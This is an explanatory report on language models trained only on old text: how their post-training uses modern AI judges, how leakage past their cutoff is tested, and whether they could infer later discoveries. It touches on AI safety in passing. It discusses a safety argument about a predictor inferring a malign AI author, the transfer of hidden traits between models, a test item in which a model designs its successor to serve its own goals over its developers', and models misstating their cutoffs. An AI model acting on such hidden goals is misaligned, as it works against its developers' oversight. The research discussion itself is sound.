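The rule also does not check the date of the passage. If the corpus contained a misdated volume from 1920, an answer taken from it would pass. One version of TypewriterLM has unexplained knowledge of the International Labour Organization, which could have entered this way, and that version was trained on the larger of two sets of grounded answers.

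The smaller set has 1,000 examples. A modern language model ranked the candidate answers by quality and by whether they made sense on their own. Claude Opus then wrote a question for each of the best answers, and people checked the results for modern knowledge. Luo and colleagues later added 30 longer dialogues. Half came from old texts written as dialogue, including catechisms and exchanges from Lucian and Dickens. The other half came from parliamentary debates of 1853–1864, with the model's side taken word for word from the speeches.

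For the larger set of 287,860 pairs, the 1913 base model wrote the questions and a modern model filtered the results. The 1913 model had learned to write questions from the 1,000 examples, so it was imitating Claude Opus.

Yan and colleagues applied a similar rule to both the questions and the answers for DatedGPT. They made a set of about 60,000 pairs for each year from 2013 to 2024, using web pages from that year's training text. A small modern model, Qwen3-4B, rated pages for quality and sorted them into factual, analytical and creative material. For the pairs meant to give practice at following formats, a simple classifier first narrowed the pages to a million candidates. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model from 2026, then turned the chosen pages into questions and answers, and a program discarded pairs that broke the rule.

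Yan and colleagues conclude that the remaining pairs contain only information from their source pages. This is nearly true of the facts, but DeepSeek still selected which parts of a page to turn into questions and what a good answer should include.

| Model | Source of the answers | What modern models did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | Modern models | Wrote the answers |
| ChronoGPT | Existing public collections | Wrote many of the examples and screened them all |
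| talkie | Old reference books, then its own replies | Judged replies and took one side of conversations |
| TypewriterLM | Words from old passages | Ranked answers and wrote 1,000 questions for the small set, filtered pairs for the large one |
| DatedGPT | Words from dated web pages | Chose pages and wrote questions and answers |

### Do the stricter methods work?

Luo and colleagues compared TypewriterLM with GPT-1900 on 376 requests that a model with only historical knowledge could plausibly answer. GPT-4o-mini, a modern model, chose the better reply to each request. TypewriterLM won 46.5% of the comparisons when trained on the small set and 42.0% when trained on the large set. With this many requests, the margin of error is about five points either way, so the small-set version may be as good as GPT-1900, while the large-set version is probably worse.

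TypewriterLM did not beat GPT-1900, even though it has more than twice as many parameters. It may have learned less from the restricted answers. The modern judge may also have favoured GPT-1900, which was trained on answers written by models much like the judge.

A second test doesn't depend on taste because it uses instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. On 263 such prompts, neither version of TypewriterLM differed significantly from GPT-1900 on any of four measures. The large-set version was also comparable to talkie on three of the four, while the small-set version did worse than talkie on all four. Since the models differ in size and training text, none of these results isolates the effect of the post-training method.

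Yan and colleagues ran a fairer comparison by giving new post-training to the base models of two rival series. The released conversational versions of ChronoGPT and PIT-4B averaged 35.6% and 40.3% on seven tests. After post-training on the word-restricted examples, the same base models averaged 36.8% and 44.0%. The largest gain was in following format instructions, which the new examples were designed to teach, but both averages still rise without that test. For ChronoGPT, training on far fewer examples written under a strict rule worked slightly better than training on 425,000 examples written freely and then screened. Restricting the words doesn't seem to lower scores much for models of this size.

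### How large is the modern influence?

No published study seems to have isolated the effect of a modern judge on a vintage model. The closest evidence comes from comparing base models with their conversational versions, but those comparisons cannot separate the judge's influence from the other effects of post-training.

In *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues compared the probability each model gave to real historical answers with the probability it gave to false or anachronistic ones. On questions of knowledge and inference, the talkie base model gave a correct answer the higher probability 44.0% of the time, and the conversational version did so only 25.1% of the time. The drop was much smaller when the models had to fill gaps in period text (39.5% to 37.4%) or choose a passage to suit a given writer and subject (24.9% to 23.8%).

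The conversational version recalls far more when it answers freely, so the 19-point drop does not reflect a loss of knowledge. The model may now predict a chatty reply where an old reference book has a terse one. That would be a real change, but post-training on wholly historical conversations might also cause it.

Luo and colleagues measured how well each model predicted short descriptions of events from before its cutoff. They scored this in bits per byte, a measure that adjusts for the length of the text. Higher numbers mean worse predictions.

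| Model | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1.138 | 1.320 |
| GPT-1900 | 1.455 | 1.541 |
| TypewriterLM, large set | 1.235 | 1.227 |
| TypewriterLM, small set | 1.235 | 1.958 |

The model that changed most was trained only on answers in the words of old texts. It went through about a thousand examples 15 times, and this repetition probably explains the change better than any modern influence. GPT-1900, which was trained on answers by modern models, changed much less. The size of the change is therefore a poor measure of how modern a model has become.

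A proper experiment would train two copies of the same base model on the same prompts, changing only the judge. Researchers could then compare the copies' style, their opinions and how often they write lists. Opinions would be the hardest to compare. Luo and colleagues warn that their model may have absorbed social values from after 1913, and that finding those values would require eliciting particular replies and judging each one.

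### A vintage model as its own judge

Levine and colleagues hope eventually to replace Claude with their own vintage base models. A vintage model would compare the replies, and its preferences would guide the training. The whole process could then follow the standards of the period.

Such a judge would have to be better at recognising a good reply than the model in training is at writing one. *Chronologic* provides some evidence that models can do this. Underwood and colleagues gave models their own low-scoring replies among other options, and those trained to reason at length could usually tell that the replies were weak. But those are modern systems, far more capable than talkie, and a judge that can't tell good replies from bad ones would only add noise.

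A base model also can't simply follow a request to rate a reply from one to five. Its builders could show it several comparisons with the verdicts filled in and let it continue the pattern, or measure the probability it assigns to words of praise after each reply. They could also train it on verdicts from the period, since many book reviews and examiners' reports survive in libraries. Luo and colleagues needed only 1,000 examples to teach their model to write questions, so a similar number might be enough to teach one to judge replies. The builders would still have to choose those examples without using a modern idea of a helpful assistant.

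A model that judges its own answers can also reinforce its own mistakes. If it rates florid non-answers highly, training will produce more of them. Builders could compare a sample of its judgments with those of people or a modern model, provided they didn't train the model on the corrections. But if they kept adjusting the process until the judgments agreed, modern preferences would still enter the model, though more slowly.

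### What an AI judge means for the safety argument

A historian may be able to tolerate a talkie that uses lists slightly too often. Such habits are a bigger problem for the safety argument, because its purpose is to keep the influence of modern AI out of the model. Talkie's base model was trained on no text written by an AI, but its conversational version was trained for a whole stage to write what a 2026 AI prefers. That stage exposed it to a signal from 96 years after its cutoff, even if none of the training text mentions AI.

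A language model might treat its post-training examples as evidence about the world, including what kind of author wrote them. No author from 1930 fits well, because the replies are even-tempered on every subject and at any length. Conversations with Claude Opus worsen this mismatch because they train the model directly on AI-written text.

The judge could also pass on its own aims to the vintage model. This is a small worry if people have good reason to trust the judge, but then they have less need for a predictor that knows nothing of AI. If they don't trust it, its preferences are poor training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model trained on plain lists of numbers written by another model could pick up that model's traits, though the effect largely disappeared when the two had different base models. A vintage model has a different base from any modern judge, so this route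 is probably weak. However, they tested training on text a model had written, not on its verdicts about text from another source.

Developers could skip post-training for the use that Hubinger and colleagues propose. Their predictor continues documents, so a request can be a title page and an opening paragraph. The talkie base model, which no AI has judged, also did best among the openly available models when Underwood and colleagues scored them by the probabilities they gave to historical answers. A researcher who works this way has to write a convincing beginning for every document, and can't ask follow-up questions or give direct instructions.

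## How can one test whether a cutoff has held?

Builders can't read a whole corpus, and outsiders often can't see it, so both have to look for leaks by testing the finished model. The main set of questions for historical models is HISTORY-EVENT, which Luo and colleagues made by copying 2,344 dated events from Wikipedia's timelines of the eighteenth to twenty-first centuries. They used it to measure how much probability a model assigns to an event's description and, in a second test, asked the model to explain the event and give its year.

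### Surprise at later events

For the surprise test, the model reads a question about what it thinks of an event, which includes a description, and then a sentence giving the year. Only the description and the year count towards the score:

BPB = NLL / (ln 2 × B).

BPB stands for bits per byte. NLL is the sum of −log p over the scored tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token, and B is the length of the scored text in bytes (one per character in plain English text). Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts natural logarithms into bits, and dividing by B lets one compare models that split text into tokens differently.

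Suppose the description and year come to 80 characters and the NLL is 63.1. The score is 63.1 / (0.693 × 80), or 1.14. If a later event of the same length has an NLL of 89.0, its score is 1.61. These scores are close to talkie's averages before and after its cutoff. The model gave a typical character a probability of about 45% in the first text and 33% in the later one. Over 80 characters, that difference makes the later text about 180 billion times less probable.

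| Model | Cutoff | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.671 | 2.254 | 1.35 |
| GPT-1900 (base) | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| TypewriterLM (base) | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| talkie (base) | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

Surprise scores rise gradually for later events in every model. In the historical models, the rise starts shortly before the cutoff, probably because books tend to discuss events some years after they happen. Levine and colleagues ran a similar test on talkie with nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the New York Times. Its scores rose most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, decades after the cutoff, and then levelled off.

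The ratio in the last column is a poor measure of how well a cutoff has held. Llama 3.1, a modern model from Meta, has almost the same ratio as talkie, but its ratio is computed from only 38 events in the two or three years after its cutoff, while talkie's covers 95 years. TimeCapsuleLLM has the lowest ratio, more likely because it predicts all text badly than because later text leaked into its training data. Comparing models on the same events is more informative. Llama's scores stay roughly flat across the twentieth century while the historical models' scores rise, so the rise isn't simply due to later descriptions being harder to predict.

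Kocur built such a comparison into his test of the Polish models. He wrote 28 sentences in the style of the period, half containing a period term and half a term from after 1918. His largest model scored 0.89 bits per byte on the period terms and 3.95 on the later ones. Bielik, a modern Polish model, scored 1.39 and 1.26. A model that was worse than Bielik overall would have scored worse on both sets. Kocur had used some of the later terms to filter the corpus, so he repeated the test with 14 that he hadn't used, including the words for penicillin, radar and helicopter. His model's score barely changed, at 4.00.

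His results also show a weakness of all surprise tests, which respond more to unfamiliar words than to unfamiliar events. The Polish phrase for "second world war" scored only 0.73, because each of its three words was ordinary in 1900, while NKWD, the abbreviation for the Soviet secret police, scored 8.17.

Yan and colleagues tested the yearly DatedGPT models on headlines about listed companies, grouped by quarter from 2013 to 2024. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log p per token and is higher when the model gives the text a lower probability. For the model with a 2020 cutoff, perplexity rose steadily from around 2020. They report the same pattern for every cutoff year and conclude that the models had not seen later text. The result is good evidence that the models were trained on little later text, but a few thousand such pages among 100 billion tokens would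 hardly change average perplexity.

### Asking the model what happened

The recall test is closer to what a user would notice. Luo and colleagues first removed 196 events whose descriptions contained a year. They then asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a modern Google model, questions about the rest and kept the 1,744 events that it recalled and dated correctly. Each historical model then answered the same questions, and Gemini graded the answers.

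Under the strict standard, an answer must give the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. The relaxed standard doesn't require the year. Correct answers about events before the cutoff show how much the model can recall, and correct answers about later events suggest leakage.

| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
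| talkie (conversational) | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM (Self-Instruct) | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| TypewriterLM (LIMA) | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-1900 (conversational) | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Self-Instruct is the version of TypewriterLM with the larger set of post-training examples, and LIMA is the version with the smaller set. Under the relaxed criterion, about nine of talkie's 1,025 answers and seven of the Self-Instruct version's 1,168 showed leakage. The one case under the strict criterion is probably the Self-Instruct version's answer about the International Labour Organization, which gave the correct year, 1919.

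Relaxed marking can count a good guess as leaked knowledge, since a model told that a treaty ended a war may guess who signed it. Strict marking misses a leaked fact if the model gets the year wrong, as a version of talkie did for two New Deal laws.

At rates this low, the judge's mistakes matter. Underwood and colleagues accept an average error rate of up to 5% from the AI judge that marks their simpler questions, which is accurate enough for comparing models that score 20% and 90%. But if a judge wrongly accepted 1% of answers about later events, it would produce about ten false leaks for talkie, more than the test found. A person can easily read nine or ten answers, so a builder should check every apparent leak by hand.

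### Why a low score doesn't prove ignorance

A leaked fact can appear in one run of a test and not in the next. Talkie has no strict leakage in the table, but in an earlier run it correctly dated the start of the New Deal to 1933. Levine and colleagues also found that it has information about the United Nations.

Asking each question many times would help detect leaks. If a model gives a leaked answer one time in ten, twenty attempts have an 88% chance of producing it at least once. The form of the question matters too. Talkie's base model recalled only 2.9% of earlier events under the strict standard, so a test of the base model alone would have missed most of what the conversational version could recall.

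A model that recalls little of its training text will also recall little of any text that leaked. If r is the true rate of correct answers on questions like these, the chance of getting none in 1,025 is (1 − r)^1025. This chance is 5% when r is about 0.29%, so even with no correct answers, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence. That limit applies to the model's recall on these questions, not to its knowledge. Dividing the limit by the model's recall rate for events before its cutoff gives an estimate of the share of later events the corpus might cover.

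| Model | Later questions, none correct | Highest likely recall | Recall before cutoff | Share of later events that could have leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie (conversational) | 1,025 | 0.29% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-1900 (conversational) | 1,246 | 0.24% | 5.6% | 4.3% |
| TypewriterLM (LIMA) | 1,168 | 0.26% | 3.6% | 7.1% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1,252 | 0.24% | 0.2% | no limit |

Mr. Chatterbox would probably have scored zero even if its corpus had covered all the later events. The last column is also optimistic for the other models, because it rests on the assumption that they recall leaked events as easily as earlier ones. A famous battle of 1815 appears in thousands of books, while a leaked event may appear on one page of a misdated volume.

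A test is more informative when the model knows its own period well. In the tests by He and colleagues, the conversational ChronoGPT models correctly answered 67 of 83 questions about presidents and 76 of 80 about major events when the answer came before their cutoff, and none when it came after. Their failure on later questions is therefore more informative than TypewriterLM's. But the United States elected few presidents in the years these models cover, so many of the questions test the same facts.

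Models can misreport their own cutoff dates, so asking a model for its cutoff is no substitute for testing it. Pęzik and colleagues found that Grok 4's stated cutoff was a year too early, and that GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021 although its knowledge ran to about September 2023. Post-training can also teach a model to decline questions about later events that it knows something about, so Pęzik and colleagues count refusals separately from wrong answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past its stated cutoff, and describes a model that denied knowing of any event from November 2023 onward.

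The existing historical models seem more likely to invent an answer than to refuse. When Kocur's model completed a sentence about the fall of the Berlin Wall, it gave the year as 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, apparently treating the union as a dynastic one. Answers like these are better evidence than a refusal that a model doesn't contain information about later events, because the model has clearly interpreted the question using its training text.

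### How clean would a model need to be for safety?

The leakage that Luo and colleagues found matters little for a study of opinion in 1913. Researchers can discard the few answers that mention later events, and one leaked volume of a government journal will not change what the model writes about marriage or empire. In finance, the harm depends on whether the leaked text reveals the outcomes the model must predict.

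For safety, the subject of a leak matters more than the number of leaks. Talkie's training data could include accounts of every battle of the Second World War without raising the probability it assigns to a powerful AI existing. But one clear account of modern AI might defeat the purpose of the cutoff, because it would be evidence that people had learned to build machines that write. In the safety argument's worked example, raising the baseline probability from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000 raised the chance of a malign author from 0.1% to 91%.

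It is unclear whether a single document could have this effect. Today's vintage models are poor at recalling events that their books describe many times, so they might learn nothing from one page about neural networks. A model capable enough to do useful research would probably learn more from the same page. The cutoff must therefore meet a stricter standard as models improve.

Tests on a sample of questions can't show that a corpus contains no modern page about AI. To show with 95% confidence that a model answers fewer than 1 in 100,000 questions correctly, a tester would have to ask about 300,000 questions and get no correct answers. Searching the corpus is more practical, because modern writing about AI uses distinctive phrases and a builder can read every passage that contains "neural network" or "machine learning". Outsiders can do this only if the builder publishes the text, as Kocur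 did. Even a full search would miss a page on which scanning errors had garbled the key phrases, so testing the model is still worthwhile.

### A test for knowledge of AI

One easy test is to have the model define words. Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM on nine words whose meanings changed with industrialisation. It defined "train" as carriages drawn by a locomotive, but "coach" as a vehicle drawn by two horses. A model with a 1930 cutoff should define "computer" as a person who calculates, or perhaps as a mechanical calculator. If its definition mentions software, text from after the cutoff has leaked into the training data.

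A more sensitive test would compare each true statement about modern AI with false ones in nearly the same words. For example, researchers could check whether a model gives "a language model learns by predicting the next word" a higher probability than the same sentence ending in "by counting the letters". Since the true and false versions use equally ordinary words, this would avoid the problem Kocur had with "second world war". A model might still guess some answers correctly, so researchers would need to estimate how often that happens by testing a model with an earlier cutoff. Testing Talkie's modern twin would show whether a model of that size can answer the questions at all.

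The researchers would also need to know how small a leak the test can detect. They could continue training three copies of the vintage model on period text, adding one document about modern AI to the first copy's text, ten to the second's and a hundred to the third's. If the test detected the leak only in the third copy, passing it would be weak evidence that the cutoff had held.

Nobody seems to have published such a test of a historical model. Yan and colleagues show one question of this kind. They asked the 2024 version of DatedGPT, a yearly model, about Claude Code, a programming tool released in February 2025, and it made up an answer. The news questions that Pęzik and colleagues selected would work as a general leakage test for a model with a cutoff at the start of 2020, but they are not specifically about AI.

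The nearest research is by Tice and colleagues, who filtered discussion of AI out of modern training text. Their questions measure how a model behaves when it plays an AI assistant, not what it knows. In one, the model must design its successor and choose whether the successor will serve the developers' goals or the model's own. A vintage model might pick an answer just for its wording. Tice and colleagues also trained all their models on a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to teach them the format, and a vintage model would lack this training. Their practice of asking each question in four wordings and in both answer orders would be worth copying.

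Even if a model passed a knowledge test, researchers would still have to measure separately whether it expects a human or a machine author.

### Later values and attitudes

HISTORY-EVENT would not show whether a model had picked up attitudes from after its cutoff. Attitudes are harder to test because they don't have dates the way events do. If a model with a 1913 cutoff knows who won an election in 1936, later text has leaked into its training data, but if it argues that women should vote, it may be repeating one of the many people who said so before 1913. A tester would have to show that the model expresses a view more often than writers of the period did.

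Kocur made this kind of comparison for spelling, which software can count, whereas someone has to judge attitudes. His largest model used the modern ending *-cja* in 27% of cases, compared with 33% in period text he had kept out of training. The uncertainty ranges overlap almost entirely. Two modern Polish models used the ending at least 96% of the time.

He also tried to measure prejudice in his largest model, which wrote 2,577 continuations of neutral prompts. About 12% of them mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. He read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced, which leaves the true rate uncertain by a factor of seven. When five modern AI models judged 301 such continuations by the same written criterion, the highest rate they reported was 6.3 times the lowest. With so much disagreement, a test could easily miss a moderate shift towards later attitudes.

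Attitudes also vary within a period. Underwood and colleagues ask how an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922 would describe Thomas Macaulay's part in bringing Western education to India. The real answer credits Indians, while one of the wrong answers, taken from a colonial commission of 1882, credits Macaulay. On questions that require writing from a given viewpoint, the conversational version of talkie scored 33 out of 100, while real period answers average 90. The low score doesn't show that talkie has modern attitudes, because a model can also fail by writing vaguely or by giving the opinion of the wrong person from the right decade.

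## Can a model work out what was discovered after its cutoff?

A vintage model is useful for new research only if it can go beyond its training text. But a model that could invent the transistor from the physics of 1930 might also infer, from old writing about machines and clues in its prompt, that machines like itself exist, which could defeat the purpose of the cutoff. The safety argument requires a model that can do the first but not the second.

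### Learning to program from examples

Programming is a good test because modern programming languages did not exist in 1930. Levine and colleagues tested pairs of vintage and modern models with the same architecture on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Each problem gives the opening of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model has to write the rest. The prompt also included several randomly chosen finished functions as examples. A problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct.

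This scoring is generous, because a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts. Even so, the vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, whose training text includes code. The vintage models improved slowly and steadily with more training compute, but all their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as one that adds two numbers, or small changes to examples in the prompt.

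In the most interesting success, the prompt contained a function that moves each letter five places along the alphabet. It computes (x + 5) mod 26, where x is the letter's position and "mod 26" means going back to the start after z. The model had to write the function that undoes this, (x − 5) mod 26, and did so by copying the first function and changing the plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

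Luck is another possible explanation. In a hundred attempts at copying a line, the model could easily change one character by accident, and the original line already contains a minus sign. Researchers could check by counting how often the model makes the same change when the task doesn't call for it. If the change was deliberate, the model showed a useful skill by applying an old idea in an unfamiliar notation, but that is far from having a new idea. Books on secret writing had long explained how to reverse a shifted alphabet.

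### The general relativity test

In the best-known proposal for a harder test, quoted in Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO*, Demis Hassabis suggested training a model with a cutoff of about 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He thought that "today's systems clearly would not be capable of doing that." HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026) reports that he described the idea again in New Delhi in February 2026, as the "Einstein test".

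The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 he proposed that a uniform gravitational field has the same effects as acceleration. By 1911 he had used this idea to predict that the sun bends starlight. He still had to describe gravity as the curvature of space and time and find the equations for it. But nearly all of this earlier work was in German, and much of the mathematics of curved spaces was in German, French or Italian. An English corpus like talkie's would miss most of it.

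Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models can't make this kind of discovery. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he reasons that AI models learn by correcting errors, and there were almost none to correct in Newton's physics. The one known anomaly, a small shift in Mercury's orbit, would have led an error-correcting system to invent an extra planet, as astronomers had done. Einstein instead began by imagining how a falling person would feel, which Zahavy thinks requires experience of having a body. He accepts that a model could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions.

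By 1911, though, Einstein had already published the assumption that Zahavy considers hardest to reach, so a model could pass Hassabis's test without disproving Zahavy's claim. A fair test of that claim would need a cutoff before 1907. His argument about errors also fits a model of planetary orbits better than a language model, which learns to predict what physicists write. Physicists criticized theories for being clumsy or inconsistent as well as inaccurate, and a language model could learn from those criticisms that an accurate theory may still need replacing.

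Modern models have since produced some new mathematics. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) mentions two cases that occurred while the paper was being written: a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. These show that a language model can contribute results that were not in its training text. But the models were very large and were trained on modern mathematics, so the cases are little evidence of how far a model could get starting from the mathematics of 1911.

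### What GPT-1900 tried in physics

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions one recent attempt at this kind of test, Machina Mirabilis, Michael Hla's project to see whether his GPT-1900 model could reason its way towards modern physics. Hla gave the model evidence about the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), blackbody radiation (the glow of hot objects) and radioactive decay. The model had to explain why nineteenth-century physics could not account for them.

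The model had a lot of help from its training. After pretraining, Hla trained it further on physics texts, then on example conversations, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and learns from their scores. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* names the method as REINFORCE. In its usual form, this method adjusts the parameters in the direction

(R − b) × ∇ log π(y|x),

where R is the score of answer y to prompt x, b is a typical score, and π(y|x) is the probability the model gave to the answer. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of change in the parameters that raises this probability fastest. Answers that score above b become more likely. Version 6 reached 0.58 on the project's own physics test after 385 steps, and a later version, v11, did better.

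That score doesn't show how much the model worked out for itself. Physicists of the 1890s had many unexplained results, and someone who knew the later history picked three that turned out to need new physics. The prompts also presented these results as a challenge to the old theories, whereas physicists at the time had to work that out for themselves. The scores used in training probably provided more hints, because a useful score has to favour some explanations over others. If it favours answers in which energy comes in fixed portions, training will push the model towards them, even if the model would never have thought of them unaided. A better measure would be the model's score before reinforcement learning, or its score on phenomena left out of that training.

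The physics models' training data may also have included the answer to one of the three problems. These models start from the one described in *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, which had extra training on physics texts from up to 1905. Max Planck had proposed in December 1900 that energy comes in fixed portions, to explain the glow of hot objects. The standard GPT-1900 base model was also trained on some text from after 1900.

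Hla therefore trained a second series, described in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, from a stricter base model and a filtered set of older physics texts. Success there would be much better evidence of discovery. His GPT-1905 model suits a different test. According to mhla, its knowledge includes Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of electrons, but not special relativity. Lorentz already had many of the equations of special relativity, so the model would mainly have to reinterpret them.

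### How leakage can look like discovery

A modern model can't take that test, because it recognises the equations. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment with a 20-billion-parameter open model. The model was given two rival explanations and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the existing theory, so guessing would score 50%. Three of the five cases were historical, and the researchers made up the other two. In one version of the experiment, they replaced all the names with arbitrary ones.

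| Case | Original names | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Two made-up cases | 83% | 25% |
| All five | 87% | 48% |

The overall drop suggests that the model had been relying partly on its memory of the history of science. Meaningful names probably also help a model follow an argument, since the model did much better with the original names even in the made-up cases, which it could not have remembered. Relativity is the clearest case of memory, because the model still chose correctly every time by recognising the expression 1/√(1 − v²), whatever the symbols were called.

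Leakage can give a vintage model the same advantage. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a certain theory by itself and a 1 in 50 chance of repeating it from a leaked text. If it states the theory, the probability that it made the discovery is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.02), or about 5%. When real discovery is less likely, the corpus has to be cleaner for a claim of discovery to be credible.

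Comparing models with different cutoffs could help distinguish working out a later theory from repeating it from misdated text. If a modern physics book is misdated to 1850, every model with a cutoff from 1880 to 1911 may have been trained on it, and all of them might state the theory about equally often. If the models were working the theory out, those with later cutoffs should do better, because their training text includes more of the papers that led to it.

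A model that guesses freely will also be right sometimes. Uzunoglu and colleagues consider statements that are missing from the training text but plausible in the light of it. If γ is the average probability that such a statement from the model is true, the expected ratio of discoveries to false claims is

γ / (1 − γ).

When γ is one half, the model makes one false claim for each discovery, and when γ is 1 in 100, it makes 99. So a report that a vintage model "predicted" something means little without a count of its wrong predictions.

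They also tested which training sets lead to more discoveries. They had models propose chemical formulas for new materials and changes to DNA sequences, then checked the proposals against data from after the models' cutoffs. Models made more correct proposals when more of the facts in their training set appeared exactly once. The effect weakened when training repeated the same data many times. This could be a problem for vintage models, whose builders often repeat a small corpus. But the experiments used modern models, and nobody seems to have checked this on a historical corpus.

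Some researchers avoid old text. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), models explored artificial worlds with altered laws of physics. A report counted as a discovery if it stated the altered laws correctly and supported them with evidence. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7% of cases, and ten other models never did. Claude Opus 5 stated the laws correctly just as often, but without adequate evidence. Leakage isn't a concern because no model can have read about an invented world. However, these tests measure how well a model runs experiments, and show little about what it could work out from existing text.

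*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) uses real history, but it tests ordinary models and limits which papers they can look up. Its protocol describes what the models remember from training as an unsolved threat to validity. A vintage model could remove most of that threat.

### Forecasting events

Predicting events needs less originality than inventing a theory, but the evidence from historical models is just as limited. In a test on New York Times events, talkie's surprisal rose most sharply for those from the 1950s and 1960s, decades after its cutoff. This delay might be a sign that the model could predict a little way past its cutoff.

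There are simpler explanations. Reports from the 1930s mostly mention people, countries and institutions that the corpus already describes, while those from the 1960s mention many new ones. Talkie had also picked up some details of the Second World War from leaked text. A better test would compare a true outcome with a false one described in similar words, such as the real winner of an election and the loser. Levine and colleagues plan further tests of how forecasts improve with model size and worsen as they reach further into the future.

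The yearly models have done better, though on easier forecasts. Yan and colleagues used DatedGPT's ratings of company headlines to simulate buying shares after good news and betting against them after bad news. The Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment divided by how much the returns vary, was 3.20 when each rating came from the previous year's model. It was 3.65 when the ratings came from the newest model, which had the benefit of hindsight. Trading costs would lower both figures, but a small model that hadn't seen the outcome could still make useful predictions a day ahead.

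Yan and colleagues also tried to isolate the benefit of hindsight. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the difference between the two models' ratings was associated with a next-day return 26.4 basis points higher. This probably overstates the benefit, because two models that make errors on different headlines would together predict better than either one alone, even if neither had been trained on text revealing the outcome.

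*Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) has similar results for models trained on series of numbers instead of text. On American data, a small model trained only on earlier data had 3.45% less squared error than a forecast based on the historical average when predicting one month ahead, and 15.12% less when predicting six months ahead.

A model can forecast accurately without any insight into particular events. *Reading or Remembering?* gave models a date and asked about economic growth. It scored the answers by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case of strong growth above one of weak growth. Random guessing scores 0.5, but models that could not have known the outcomes scored up to 0.64 using only general expectations about dates and eras. Tests of talkie's foresight should therefore compare it with a forecast based on how often such events happen, rather than with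 random guessing.

### Piecing together what the text leaves out

Leaving a fact out of the training text may not keep a model from learning it. In the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans compares this to crossing out dangerous information in thousands of documents. The words around each gap remain, and a model that combined enough of them might work out what was missing.

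Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested a simple form of this. They trained GPT-3.5 further on statements of the distance and direction between known cities and five hidden ones, which had names like "City 50337". One of the hidden cities was Paris. The model saw about 5,000 statements for each hidden city. No single statement identified the city, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from it. Afterwards, with none of these statements in the prompt and no written reasoning, the model could often name the hidden city and its country and say what people ate there.

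Models could also say whether a coin was biased after training on single tosses, and write out a mathematical function after training on separate pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues compared them on. But the ability was unreliable, and GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions at all. GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of training it on them. Evans had asked some alignment researchers beforehand whether models could make such inferences, and they said no for most of the results.

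This experiment is less worrying for vintage models than it first seems. Paris was already in the model's training data, so the model had to connect a new label to an existing concept. A model trained only on text from before 1930 would have to form the concept of a language model before it could connect clues to it. Results from filtering are also reassuring. When O'Brien and colleagues removed biology texts from modern training data, their strictly filtered model did no better than chance on the harder version of the test, although plenty of related biology remained. However, their models were small, and GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 suggests that larger models are better at combining hints.

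*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies how models use facts from earlier training to explain data they are given later. It also cites a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that models can describe a behaviour they were trained to show without having been given a description of it. A vintage model trained to answer questions from strangers might therefore be able to say that it does this, even if no document had described it doing so.

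### What could a capable 1930 model conclude about AI?

Nobody seems to have tested whether a model can work out what was discovered after its cutoff, and today's vintage models are too weak for a test to settle the question. Willison asked talkie to generate an SVG, a picture written as code, of a pelican riding a bicycle. It replied that such a picture "was generated in 1860" and described how the pelican sat. A more capable model might have tried to infer what an SVG was and who would ask for one, though how much it could conclude is debatable.

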